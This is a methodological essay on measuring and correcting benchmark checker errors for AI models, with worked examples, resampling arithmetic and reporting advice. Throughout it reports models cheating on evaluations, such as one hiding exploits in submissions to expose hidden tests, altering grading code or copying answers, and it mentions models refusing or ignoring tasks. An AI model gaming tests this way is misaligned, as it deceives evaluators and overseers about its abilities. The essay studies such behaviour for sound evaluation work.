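The pooled adjustment leaves GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied, even though one has nearly twice as many unflagged passes as the other. Kouremetis and colleagues warn that each model ran only once per prompt and that differences of four tasks or fewer could be chance. The difference between these two models is seven tasks, which is above that limit, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ by only four, which could be chance.

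An evaluator also can't predict the rate from how capable a model is. CAISI found successful cheating only in two of the more recent and capable models it tested, but Kouremetis and colleagues saw no systematic relationship across their 22 models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend either. Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. AISI's percentages include unsuccessful attempts, so they don't belong in the table above.

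### Repeated attempts

An error rate measured on single attempts also doesn't carry over to a score that allows many attempts. If a model can't solve a task and the checker accepts 2% of wrong outputs, at least one of 100 independent attempts will pass with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the model can't solve 30% of a benchmark's tasks, these false passes add about 26 points to pass@100.

The average rate is not enough for this calculation, because the result depends on how the errors are spread over the tasks. All three cases below have an average false acceptance rate of 2%:

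| Tasks that the model can't do | Share that pass within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task's tests accept 2% of wrong outputs | 87% |
| Half of the tasks accept 4%, the rest none | 49% |
| 2% of the tasks accept everything, the rest nothing | 2% |

Assuming the same false acceptance rate on every task always gives the highest figure, so an evaluator who knows only the average rate can treat that figure as an upper limit. An accurate correction requires false acceptance rates for individual tasks or an audit of the passes from repeated attempts.

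Iyengar found the same problem with language-model judges on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, but those averages did not reflect how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A forecast that used each question's own error rates predicted 4.6 points.

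Some security evaluations report scores of this kind. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Cybench results as the best of ten attempts, with Qwen3-Coder passing 10 of the 40 tasks. Suppose that on each task it can't do, a model has a 0.3% chance per attempt of passing by a disallowed route. Its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is then 3%. If the chance per attempt is 15%, the chance over ten attempts is 80%.

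### Resampling until the checker accepts

Developers also use checkers outside benchmarks, by having a model keep trying until an output passes the tests and then using that output as its answer. They hope this will let a cheap, weak model match an expensive one, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that it often can't, however many attempts it makes.

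More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make any particular pass more trustworthy. For a task with true rate θ and pass rate *p*, the chance of handing over a correct output within *k* attempts is

$$\frac{\theta(1-r)}{p}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that something passes, which approaches 1. The fraction in front is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it sets the ceiling. If the model is right 10% of the time on a task and the checker accepts 2% of wrong outputs and all correct ones, the ceiling is 0.10/0.118, or 85%:

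| Attempts | Something passes | The output handed over is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 60.6% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 84.7% |

A model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt will always beat this one. A perfect checker would remove the ceiling. Proof checkers for formal mathematics are close to perfect, but unit tests and language-model judges are not.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and MBPP. They generated at least 200 programs per task for each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, used the original tests as the checker, and used the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Several models could not have reached GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from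 a subset of tasks with poor tests, as one would expect if the cause is the tests rather than something general about weak models.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. If the penalty for a wrong program is four times the value of a correct one, submitting a program that passes the checker makes sense only when more than 80% of such passes are correct. A model's first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, so later passes are mainly on hard tasks, where they are more often wrong. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even when computing time was free. The share of wrong passes rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

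The experiments cover short Python tasks with human-written tests, and the four models are old. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that accepts some wrong outputs, but its value must be measured for each model and benchmark.

Later work supports the ceiling. Iyengar presents the rise from 1.5% to 31% as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, which is confusing, because they had found that weaker models' passes are wrong more often. The two results have different denominators and are compatible. Suppose that the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 85%, and that the checker accepts all correct outputs:

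| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that pass (false acceptance rate) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong passes, as a share of all attempts | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Passes that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 11.9% | 5.2% |

The stronger model has few wrong outputs, so few of its passes are wrong even if the checker's false acceptance rate is high. Its raw lead over the weaker model is 78 points, while its true lead is 75. The checker's errors widen the gap here, which could not happen if the error rates were equal for both models.

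Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the chance of a correct final answer by at most the number of attempts times the average false acceptance rate. With three attempts and a rate of 2%, the loss is at most 6 points. This bound is useful for small numbers of attempts, but large numbers require a model of the checker's errors. In tests with a simulated checker, Iyengar used 32 attempts per task to forecast success at up to 8,192. A fitted curve that ignored the checker's errors was off by 7.6 points on average, and a formula that included them was off by 1.9. With HumanEval's real tests and a limit of about 128 attempts, the gap was much smaller, with the curve off by 2.1 points and the formula by 1.7.

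*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same deterioration in mathematics. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to get an answer accepted, then had experts review a random sample of the accepted answers. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more of its accepted answers were wrong. Language-model judges reviewed the same answers and underestimated how many were wrong, so an audit of pass@*k* results should include human reviews of tasks that passed only once or twice.

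### When a pooled estimate is defensible

A pooled estimate is good enough when the differences between models are too small to affect the claim. If the evaluator corrects a model's score with a pooled false acceptance rate *a* when the model's own rate is *a*′, the corrected pass rate is off by

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(a'-a)}{1-a-r}$$

When two models are about 10 points apart after correction, with a denominator of 0.85, the difference in false acceptance rates needed to create the whole lead depends on how often the models are right. If both are right about 80% of the time, the rates would have to differ by some 42 points. That is more than the full range Iyengar measured on HumanEval, so using one rate for both models would be reasonable. If both are right about 30% of the time, a difference of 12 points would be enough, and each model needs its own labels. Differences in the false rejection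 rate, by contrast, matter most for strong models.

Testing whether the rates are equal requires many labelled outputs. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero, but warns that passing this check is necessary, not sufficient, because a small calibration set gives an interval wide enough to include almost any value. To measure the difference between two false acceptance rates near 10% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 277 wrong outputs from each model. For models that are wrong 30% of the time, that means labelling over 900 random outputs from each. Auditing each model separately takes far fewer labels. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, 150 reviews gave a corrected pass rate to within 5 points.

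Fiedler allows that once an evaluator has shown a judge to be stable for a set of models, later evaluations of those models can reuse the calibration. Iyengar's results are evidence against extending it to a new model, and the catalogue results are evidence against extending it to a new dataset. The remaining case for reuse is repeat runs of the same models on the same benchmark, with the same prompt, tools and number of attempts.

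A pooled rate is also valid for a claim about the whole group. The 37.1% fairly describes what 22 models did together on 23 Cybench tasks with web search and no instruction against cheating. A claim about one of those models requires a review of that model's transcripts, and a new review if the prompt or tools change. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 11 flagged passes to none after a three-sentence instruction.

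## Reporting a strict and a lenient score together

Sometimes an evaluator can't determine, even after further review, whether an accepted output should count. The task may not specify the right behavior, as with two thirds of the suspicious patches examined in the PatchDiff study, or the model may have reached a correct answer by a disallowed route. The evaluator can grade the same attempts twice, counting the doubtful passes as failures for a strict score and as successes for a lenient score, and publish both.

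Suppose a model makes 500 attempts, with 300 clear passes, 50 doubtful passes and 150 failures. The strict score is 300/500, or 60%, and the lenient score is 350/500, or 70%.

### Errors outside the doubtful class

The true rate is certain to lie between 60% and 70% only if all the checker's undetected errors are among the 50 doubtful passes. If *e* is the share of clear passes that are wrong, *g* the share of doubtful passes that are right, and *u* the share of failures that are right, the true rate is

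$$\theta = 0.60(1-e) + 0.10\,g + 0.30\,u$$

If *e* and *u* are zero, the true rate θ rises from 60% to 70% as *g* goes from 0 to 1. But if 30 of the clear passes are wrong and only 10 of the doubtful passes are right, θ is 56%, which is below the strict score.

The true rate can exceed the lenient score if the checker rejects correct outputs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures of agents that operate a browser or desktop. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 of the 150 runs (10.7%, with an interval from 6.7% to 16.6%), the checker had rejected correct work. If 16 of the 150 failures in the example were also correct, the true rate could be as high as 73.2%.

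Dong and colleagues could not decide five further cases. An evaluator can also put failures like these in the doubtful class, which leaves the strict score at 60% and raises the lenient score to 71%.

### The range and the margin of error

A confidence interval allows for chance in which attempts the evaluator happened to run. The range from 60% to 70% has another cause, which is that nobody knows how to count 50 of those attempts. Each end of the range therefore needs its own sampling interval:

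| | Score | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| Lenient | 70% | 66.0% to 74.0% |

These intervals treat the attempts as independent. An evaluator could report the result as "60% to 70%, or 55.7% to 74.0% with sampling error". The outer interval is slightly wider than it needs to be, because the true rate can't be at both ends at once. Using 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96 narrows it to 56.4% to 73.4%.

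With 5,000 attempts and the same proportions, the sampling margins shrink to about ± 1.4 points, but the range is still 60% to 70%, and only resolving doubtful cases narrows it. If an expert reviews a random 25 of the 50 doubtful passes and finds 15 right, the estimate for these 500 attempts becomes 66% ± 1.4 points. This estimate still depends on the clear passes and failures containing no errors.

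One model's lead over another is safe only if its strict score exceeds the other's lenient score. Suppose a second model has a strict score of 58% and a lenient score of 66%. The first model leads under both rules, but if all its doubtful passes are wrong and all the second model's are right, the second model is ahead by 66% to 60%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The doubtful class mattered far more in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that there were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

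METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
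| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and the lenient estimate of 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. The interval around the strict estimate ends at 40 hours, well short of 270, so a reader who saw only the strict result would badly underestimate how much the result depends on the scoring rule. According to Transformer, the strict estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the lenient rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6.

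The strict figure is also not a firm lower limit, because METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects. Any cheating it missed still counts as success and makes 11.3 hours too high. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. New runs with changed instructions could help separate the two possibilities. METR believes that prompt wording affects how often models cheat, as it did in Dreadnode's Cybench runs.

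METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Why discarding runs is not neutral

Discarding the doubtful passes gives a score between the strict and lenient ones, but it assumes that doubtful passes are right as often as the other attempts are. In the example with 500 attempts, it leaves 300 passes out of 450, or 66.7%, which is the same score as counting two thirds of the doubtful passes as right. The assumption fails if models take shortcuts mainly on the tasks they find hardest.

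Suppose that the 500 attempts divide like this:

| | Clear passes | Doubtful passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 short tasks | 290 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 long tasks | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Discarding removes 40 of the long tasks and only 10 of the short ones, so long tasks fall from 20% of the sample to 13%. The model passes 74.4% of the remaining short tasks and 16.7% of the remaining long ones. Weighting those rates by the original mix of tasks gives 62.8%, so discarding makes the score 3.9 points too high even if the discarded attempts were otherwise typical for tasks of that length.

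Reweighting would not have fixed METR's estimate, because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The remaining runs provide so little information about long tasks that the estimate's upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

If an evaluator discards doubtful attempts that failed as well as those that passed, the result can even fall outside the range. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives figures that illustrate this. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI let two other Claude models take over when it did. It then published scores with and without credit for the tasks on which they had helped:

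| Benchmark | Tasks with help | Help counts as failure | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.03% | 85.02% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.69% | 22.90% |

On SRE Bench, the percentages correspond to 28 passes without help and 32 with it. Discarding the 195 tasks with help would leave 28 passes out of 67, or 41.8%, nearly double the lenient score. The tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without refusing were evidently not typical of the benchmark.

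Excluding tasks is safer when the decision can't depend on how the model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports leaving out 16 of the 1,251 tasks in Legal Agent Benchmark because of faulty data that Anthropic had identified before testing. When a failure appears during a run, an evaluator can keep the task and count it as zero. *RSIAgent* (2026) did this for one of 82 tasks after a setup fault, which can lower the score by at most 1.2 points.

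### Automatic and manual scores on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In December 2025, its developers published both automatic and manually corrected scores for the same agent in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, raised Claude Opus 4.5's automatic score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading added another 17 points, bringing the score to 95%.

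The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval around their results. With three runs, the standard formula extends about five standard deviations on either side of the average. When all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point, so the checker rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the checker rejected answers based on valid readings of them. These faults affected eight tasks. The developers checked the model's answers to those tasks and marked them all correct. They also removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online.

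The developers describe regrading only answers that the checker had rejected, so the 95% is an upper limit, as with any audit of failures. Comparing the 95% with another model's automatic score is also unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% with the same software before any correction, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.5 is 78%.

### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Some benchmarks publish a strict and a more generous score for a different reason. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its checkers divide each task into an average of 27 checkpoints. If *sᵢ* is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task *i*, the two scores over *N* tasks are

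$$\text{binary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i=1\} \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

The binary score gives credit only for a complete task, while the partial score also gives credit for progress. Both are calculated as if every checkpoint verdict were correct, so neither accounts for checker errors. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equal checkpoints on every task gets a partial score of 96% and a binary score of 0%. If the last checkpoint wrongly rejects its work each time, the agent has completed every task, and its true pass rate is 100%, higher than both scores.

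Binary scores are also much more sensitive to false rejections. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied checkpoints, independently of one another, a perfect run's partial score falls by one percentage point on average, but 24% of perfect runs will fail at least one of their 27 checkpoints. Legal Agent Benchmark uses a language-model judge and has a median of 56 criteria per task, so the same error rate would fail 43% of perfect documents. On that benchmark, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.09% of tasks and met 90.81% of the criteria on average. Even a fairly accurate judge's errors could account for a sizeable part of that gap.

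The two rules can rank agents differently. In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, with several actions allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 18.2% to 13.0% on binary completion but trailed it by 48.9% to 49.5% on partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for its larger model. Claude Opus 4.8's best binary score is lower, at 20.6%, but its partial score is higher, at 54.8%. All these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

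Later announcements differ in more than the rule:

| Published by | Model | Tasks and grading | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, with further fixes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | August release, with further fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 5 | August release, offline tasks only | — | 70.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks only | — | 72.6% |
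| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | August release, offline tasks only | — | 65.7% |

Anthropic changed some task files and grading scripts, reported the changes to the benchmark's developers, and averaged five runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the 82-task offline subset and reports the best score across effort settings. Its figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from the benchmark's developers, who used the official tasks and grading.

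The two announcements do not establish whether Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra is better at the benchmark. Fable 5.1's reported partial-credit score is 5.3 points higher, but Opus 5's score differs by 5.2 points between the announcements, so the different conditions could account for almost the entire lead. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 zero on tasks where its safety filters intervened, which lowers its score.

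### Letting readers choose

Publishing two scores lets a developer advertise the higher one and a critic quote the lower one. Using more scoring rules also allows more models to rank first. Among the three top entries on a coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra leads under the "strict" rule with 16.33%, GPT-5.6 Sol under the "isolated" rule with 32.14%, and Claude Opus 5.5 under the "core" rule with 73.98%. Their leads over the second-best of the three are only four, one and six of the benchmark's 196 checkpoints, respectively.

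A developer that publishes only one score chooses between the strict and lenient measures before anyone else sees the results. Binary completion is OSWorld 2.0's main measure, but OpenAI's announcement gives only partial-credit scores. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, an independent leaderboard, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's binary score is unpublished. Anthropic gives both scores for OSWorld 2.0 but reports only the average share of criteria met on another benchmark, GDP.pdf. When both scores are published, readers can at least see when someone has quoted the more flattering one.

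Readers may also handle a range better than the objection assumes. METR put its strict and lenient estimates in the same sentence, and articles in Transformer, eWeek (*METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026) and The Decoder (*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*) all reported both. Three articles are weak evidence, though, and METR's caveats made it hard to quote one figure alone.

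An evaluator can limit selective quoting by naming the rule for the headline score before running the model. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, and the other two estimates show how much that rule affects the result. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* plots binary completion and keeps the partial scores in a data file, which is consistent, but readers can easily overlook the partial scores. The evaluator also needs to define a doubtful pass in advance, since calling fewer outputs doubtful can make the range look narrower.

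Someone who has to act on the result can check whether both scores lead to the same decision. The CORE-Bench developers had planned to open a private set of new papers once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5's automatic score of 78% was below that threshold and its corrected score of 95% was above it, so the decision depended on the manual review. If the threshold had been 70%, the developers could have opened the new set without regrading any answers, provided they trusted the checker's passes.

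## Why checker error is seldom published

Evaluators rarely publish an audit of their checker, although auditing 150 outputs was enough to correct the pass rate in the earlier 500-task example to within 5 points. Fiedler, citing three papers, says that research using language-model judges commonly reports raw judge scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general observation that agent benchmarks typically report only whether each attempt passed or failed. Neither source counts how many leaderboards or system cards (the reports that developers release with new models) include an error estimate, so it is unclear how rare such estimates are.

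### What careful evaluators publish

Epoch AI's results page for SWE-bench Verified describes the test setup in detail, including the prompt, tools, token limits, excluded tasks and every version change. A reader can use the number of tasks, 484, to work out that a score of 80% has a sampling margin of about 3.6 points, but can't work out how often the tests accept wrong patches. The only figure for grading faults is Brand and Denain's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

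The table compares that page with three other publications by organisations that examine their own or other people's grading:

| Publication | Sampling interval | Estimate of grading error | Size of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | None in the text | 5% to 10% of tasks | Not on the page |
| AISI, cheating in cyber evaluations | None in the text | Lower bounds on attempted cheating | Not in the text |
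| Hamin and Edelman, cheating in CAISI's logs | None | At least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, by benchmark and method | Not on the page |
| METR, maintainer review | Yes | 24.2 points between tests and maintainers | 296 model patches, 47 human patches |

Only METR has published enough information for a reader to recompute a corrected pass rate, and it did so in a research project about the checker rather than in a routine report on a new model.

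AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected. On tasks where a model must find a secret string, a wrong string should not pass, so cheating is probably the main source of undeserved passes and the right thing to check for. But AISI doesn't state how many transcripts its staff read or how they chose them. If they read 300 random passes and found no cheating, the true share of passes obtained by cheating is probably below 1%, but if they read only 30, it could be as high as 10%.

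AISI also used a language model to search for attempted cheating and tested this monitor on examples that people had already identified. AISI used the test to estimate how many cases the monitor misses, but its text does not include the number. The estimate may be too low, because cheating that people have already spotted is probably easier to detect.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives the CAISI figures as shares of all logs, so they can be subtracted from a pass rate for the same logs. If models had passed 50% of the runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, at most 45.2% of the runs would have been passes without cheating. The page does not break the figures down by model, so the subtraction works only for the whole collection of logs.

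### The cost of reviewing outputs

Kirgis and colleagues think log review has not become standard because doing it well takes time and money, and evaluators who skip it face few consequences. This is the most direct explanation on record, and some of the eleven researchers work at organisations that run evaluations. But they present it as their belief and did not survey developers or benchmark operators.

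In a UK AISI case study, nine models attempted each of 71 security tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read. If all of them were that long, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read them.

Estimating an error rate doesn't require reading every transcript, though. A random sample of 384 would estimate any share to within 5 points and take about 256 hours to read. That is a lot of work for a volunteer leaderboard but little for a company that trains frontier models.

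Spot checks may also miss infrequent behaviour, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out. If 0.3% of runs involve successful cheating, a random sample of 100 runs has only a 26% chance of containing a case. An evaluator who wants to catch every cheat therefore needs an automated search. But overlooking such rare cases changes the pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so spot checks are good enough for correcting it. The cost of labels is a good reason not to review every run, but a weaker reason to publish no error estimate.

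### New models need new labels

The audit must also be repeated for each new model, which Fiedler says can be a substantial ongoing cost where models change often. Auditing 150 outputs from each of 20 models on a leaderboard would take 3,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours at 40 minutes per review.

Changing the checker costs less because, as Fiedler notes, an evaluator can run a new judge on outputs that people have already labelled instead of buying new labels. The evaluator still has to measure the new judge's errors. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises researchers to revalidate an automated scanner whenever they change the model behind it.

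AISI reports that checking for cheating already slows its work, and it expects faster release cycles to put more pressure on outside evaluators. So there is good evidence that repeated checking is a burden, but we can only infer that this burden is why a particular leaderboard publishes no error rate.

### Disagreement about what counts as wrong

Evaluators may also hesitate to publish checker error because they do not agree on the reference judgement. While reviewing its logs, CAISI realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred setup, so CAISI learned how the others ran it from transcripts they had posted. Without an agreed rule on internet access, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a patch copied from a newer version of the project should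 count, and would then publish different error rates for the same tests.

UK AISI had a similar problem defining "issue". Its researchers suggest that an issue could be anything in a transcript that affects a claim about the model's capability, or a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to get good work out of the model. A reviewer using the second definition would look only for scores that are too low.

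These disagreements are real, but nobody in these sources gives them as a reason for withholding an estimate. Researchers can also address them simply by naming the standard and, if necessary, publishing both a strict and a lenient score.

### Rivals who report raw scores

The commercial explanation is also an inference. Suppose two developers' models both score 80% on the 500-task benchmark and both have a corrected rate of 68.8%. If only one developer pays for an audit and publishes the corrected rate, its model will appear about 11 points worse than an equal rival to readers who compare the headline figures.

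This fits what Kirgis and colleagues write about the lack of accountability, but competition can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI has no model of its own to promote, and its page doesn't give a false acceptance rate either. Publishing the raw and corrected rates together would also remove much of the disadvantage. A leaderboard operator could audit every model in the same way, so no developer would have to be the first to report a corrected rate.

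### Access to outputs and fear of exploitation

Leaderboard operators who collect only scores from developers can't audit the outputs behind them. This obstacle is becoming less common for coding benchmarks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs. CAISI reports that after someone discovered that models could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders used the SWE-bench logs to review old submissions and assess how much the loophole had affected the results.

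Auditors may have only partial access. AISI, for example, did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Without the model's reasoning, an auditor can still check whether a patch works and can usually recognise a disallowed search from the commands the model ran. To check a language-model judge, the auditor needs the judge's input, instructions and verdict. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging all three.

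Kirgis and colleagues expect many benchmark creators and developers to resist releasing logs because of concerns about trade secrets, privacy and contamination (test material getting into a model's training data). CAISI also mentions commercial secrecy, and warns that published solutions could end up in training data or be found by models during an evaluation. It suggests measures such as giving solutions only to people who request them and releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks.

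All these concerns apply to transcripts and solutions. They don't justify withholding an error rate, since nobody can learn which tests to exploit from "the tests accept 12% of wrong patches". A list of the tasks with weak tests would be more useful to a cheat. Some benchmark operators may withhold error rates because of these concerns, but none of these sources documents a case.

### Do developers look harder for errors that lower their scores?

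If competition influences what developers publish, they are probably more willing to report checker errors that lower their scores than errors that raise them. Consistent with this, OpenAI's original review for SWE-bench Verified, its February 2026 audit of that benchmark, and the regrading of CORE-Bench all focused on correct work that the checker might have rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues' list of evaluation faults has the same slant. They often give the size of the effect for faults that lower scores. For example, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%. They list examples of faults that raise scores, such as copied answers and altered grading code, but give no effect sizes for them. They do include the finding that maintainers would not merge half of the passing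 SWE-bench patches, but they classify it as a question of real-world usefulness rather than an inflated score.

Their own case study looks for underestimates as well. They examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, using 13 models and counting a task as solved only if the model passed it five times out of five. To develop their criteria for faulty tasks, they looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks that more capable models failed relatively often. Language-model judges then assessed the results, and the researchers checked the judges' findings by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

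| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Expected actions conflict with the policy given to the agent | 9 |
| Ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer | 8 |
| Database or grading error | 8 |

Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Half of the tasks remained, so the average on the removed half must have been about 1.6%. The review therefore removed almost no tasks that models reliably passed, even though an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the same airline benchmark.

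Besides self-interest, another possible reason for this pattern is that evaluators tend to investigate results that surprise them, such as unexpectedly low scores. In the worked example by Dubois and colleagues, many of whom work for AISI, researchers open the transcripts because a model did worse than expected on security tasks, and they find that it had been refusing. The UK AISI case study similarly began with a manual review of failed attempts at ten tasks, which led the researchers to discover that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. They also checked for one sign of undeserved passes, transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the grading must have been broken, and found none.

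The AISI and CAISI reviews show that government institutes have also looked for inflated scores, and OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro had a category for weak tests. The examples support the suspicion that reviewers study false rejection more than false acceptance, but they are too few to show how much of the difference comes from commercial interest.

### What official guidance asks for

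In its November 2025 practices, CAISI encourages evaluators to share their transcripts, and asks those who can't to consider describing how they configured the evaluation and reviewed the transcripts. CAISI also suggests discarding runs with cheating when it is rare, or having the scoring system count them as failures when it is common. Discarding a few runs does little harm, but an evaluator should still report how many were discarded.

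In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of more general guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary, with one of three sections covering how to analyse and report results.

The most detailed official advice on checking the checker is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Beyond validating automated scores against human judgements, evaluators should:

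- report results with standard errors or another measure of uncertainty;
- keep full logs of both the model's work and the judge's grading;
- record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and the scoring settings.

The guidance also suggests using several judges, measuring how often they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. For transcript review, it directs evaluators particularly to failed runs and anomalous outputs, which could reinforce the existing slant towards false rejections. A footnote adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

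For the human validation, Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample that covers passes, failures, uncertain cases and every category the scanner can assign, including outputs it did not flag. Ideally, the people labelling the sample should not see the scanner's verdicts. As in any stratified audit, the evaluator then has to weight the results.

Neither CAISI's practices nor the international guidance asks evaluators to publish a false acceptance rate, a false rejection rate or the size of the validation sample. The international guidance's omission is strange, because anyone who follows it will already have those numbers. Fiedler's checklist for language-model judges, which has no official standing, does ask for them. It also asks evaluators to explain what each interval covers, such as the choice of test questions, the size of the calibration set or variation between repeated runs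 of the judge.

### A sample report entry

An entry for the 500-task example could look like this. The names and review procedure are invented, and the numbers come from the audit of 150 outputs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version of 1 September 2026, high reasoning effort |
| Benchmark and checker | Benchmark B, version 1.2, all 500 tasks; unit tests from the same version |
| Conditions | One attempt per task, no internet access |
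| Raw pass rate | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Corrected pass rate, these 500 tasks | 68.8% (63.9% to 73.7%) |
| Corrected pass rate, tasks of this kind | 68.8% (62.4% to 75.2%) |
| False acceptance rate | 38% (29% to 48%) |
| False rejection rate | 1.2% (about 0.6% to 3%) |
| Audit | 100 of 400 passes, 15 wrong; 50 of 100 failures, 2 right; none undecided |
| Sampling rule | Random within passes and within failures |
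| Reference judgement | Two engineers per output, who did not see the checker's verdict; a third settled disagreements |
| What counts as wrong | The patch fails to do what the task asked or breaks other code; style ignored |
| Disallowed routes | None found in the transcripts of the 100 audited passes |

The audit covered a quarter of the passes and half of the failures, so a reader who checks the two error rates against the audit counts has to weight the counts first. The unweighted counts would give a false acceptance rate of only 24% (15/63).
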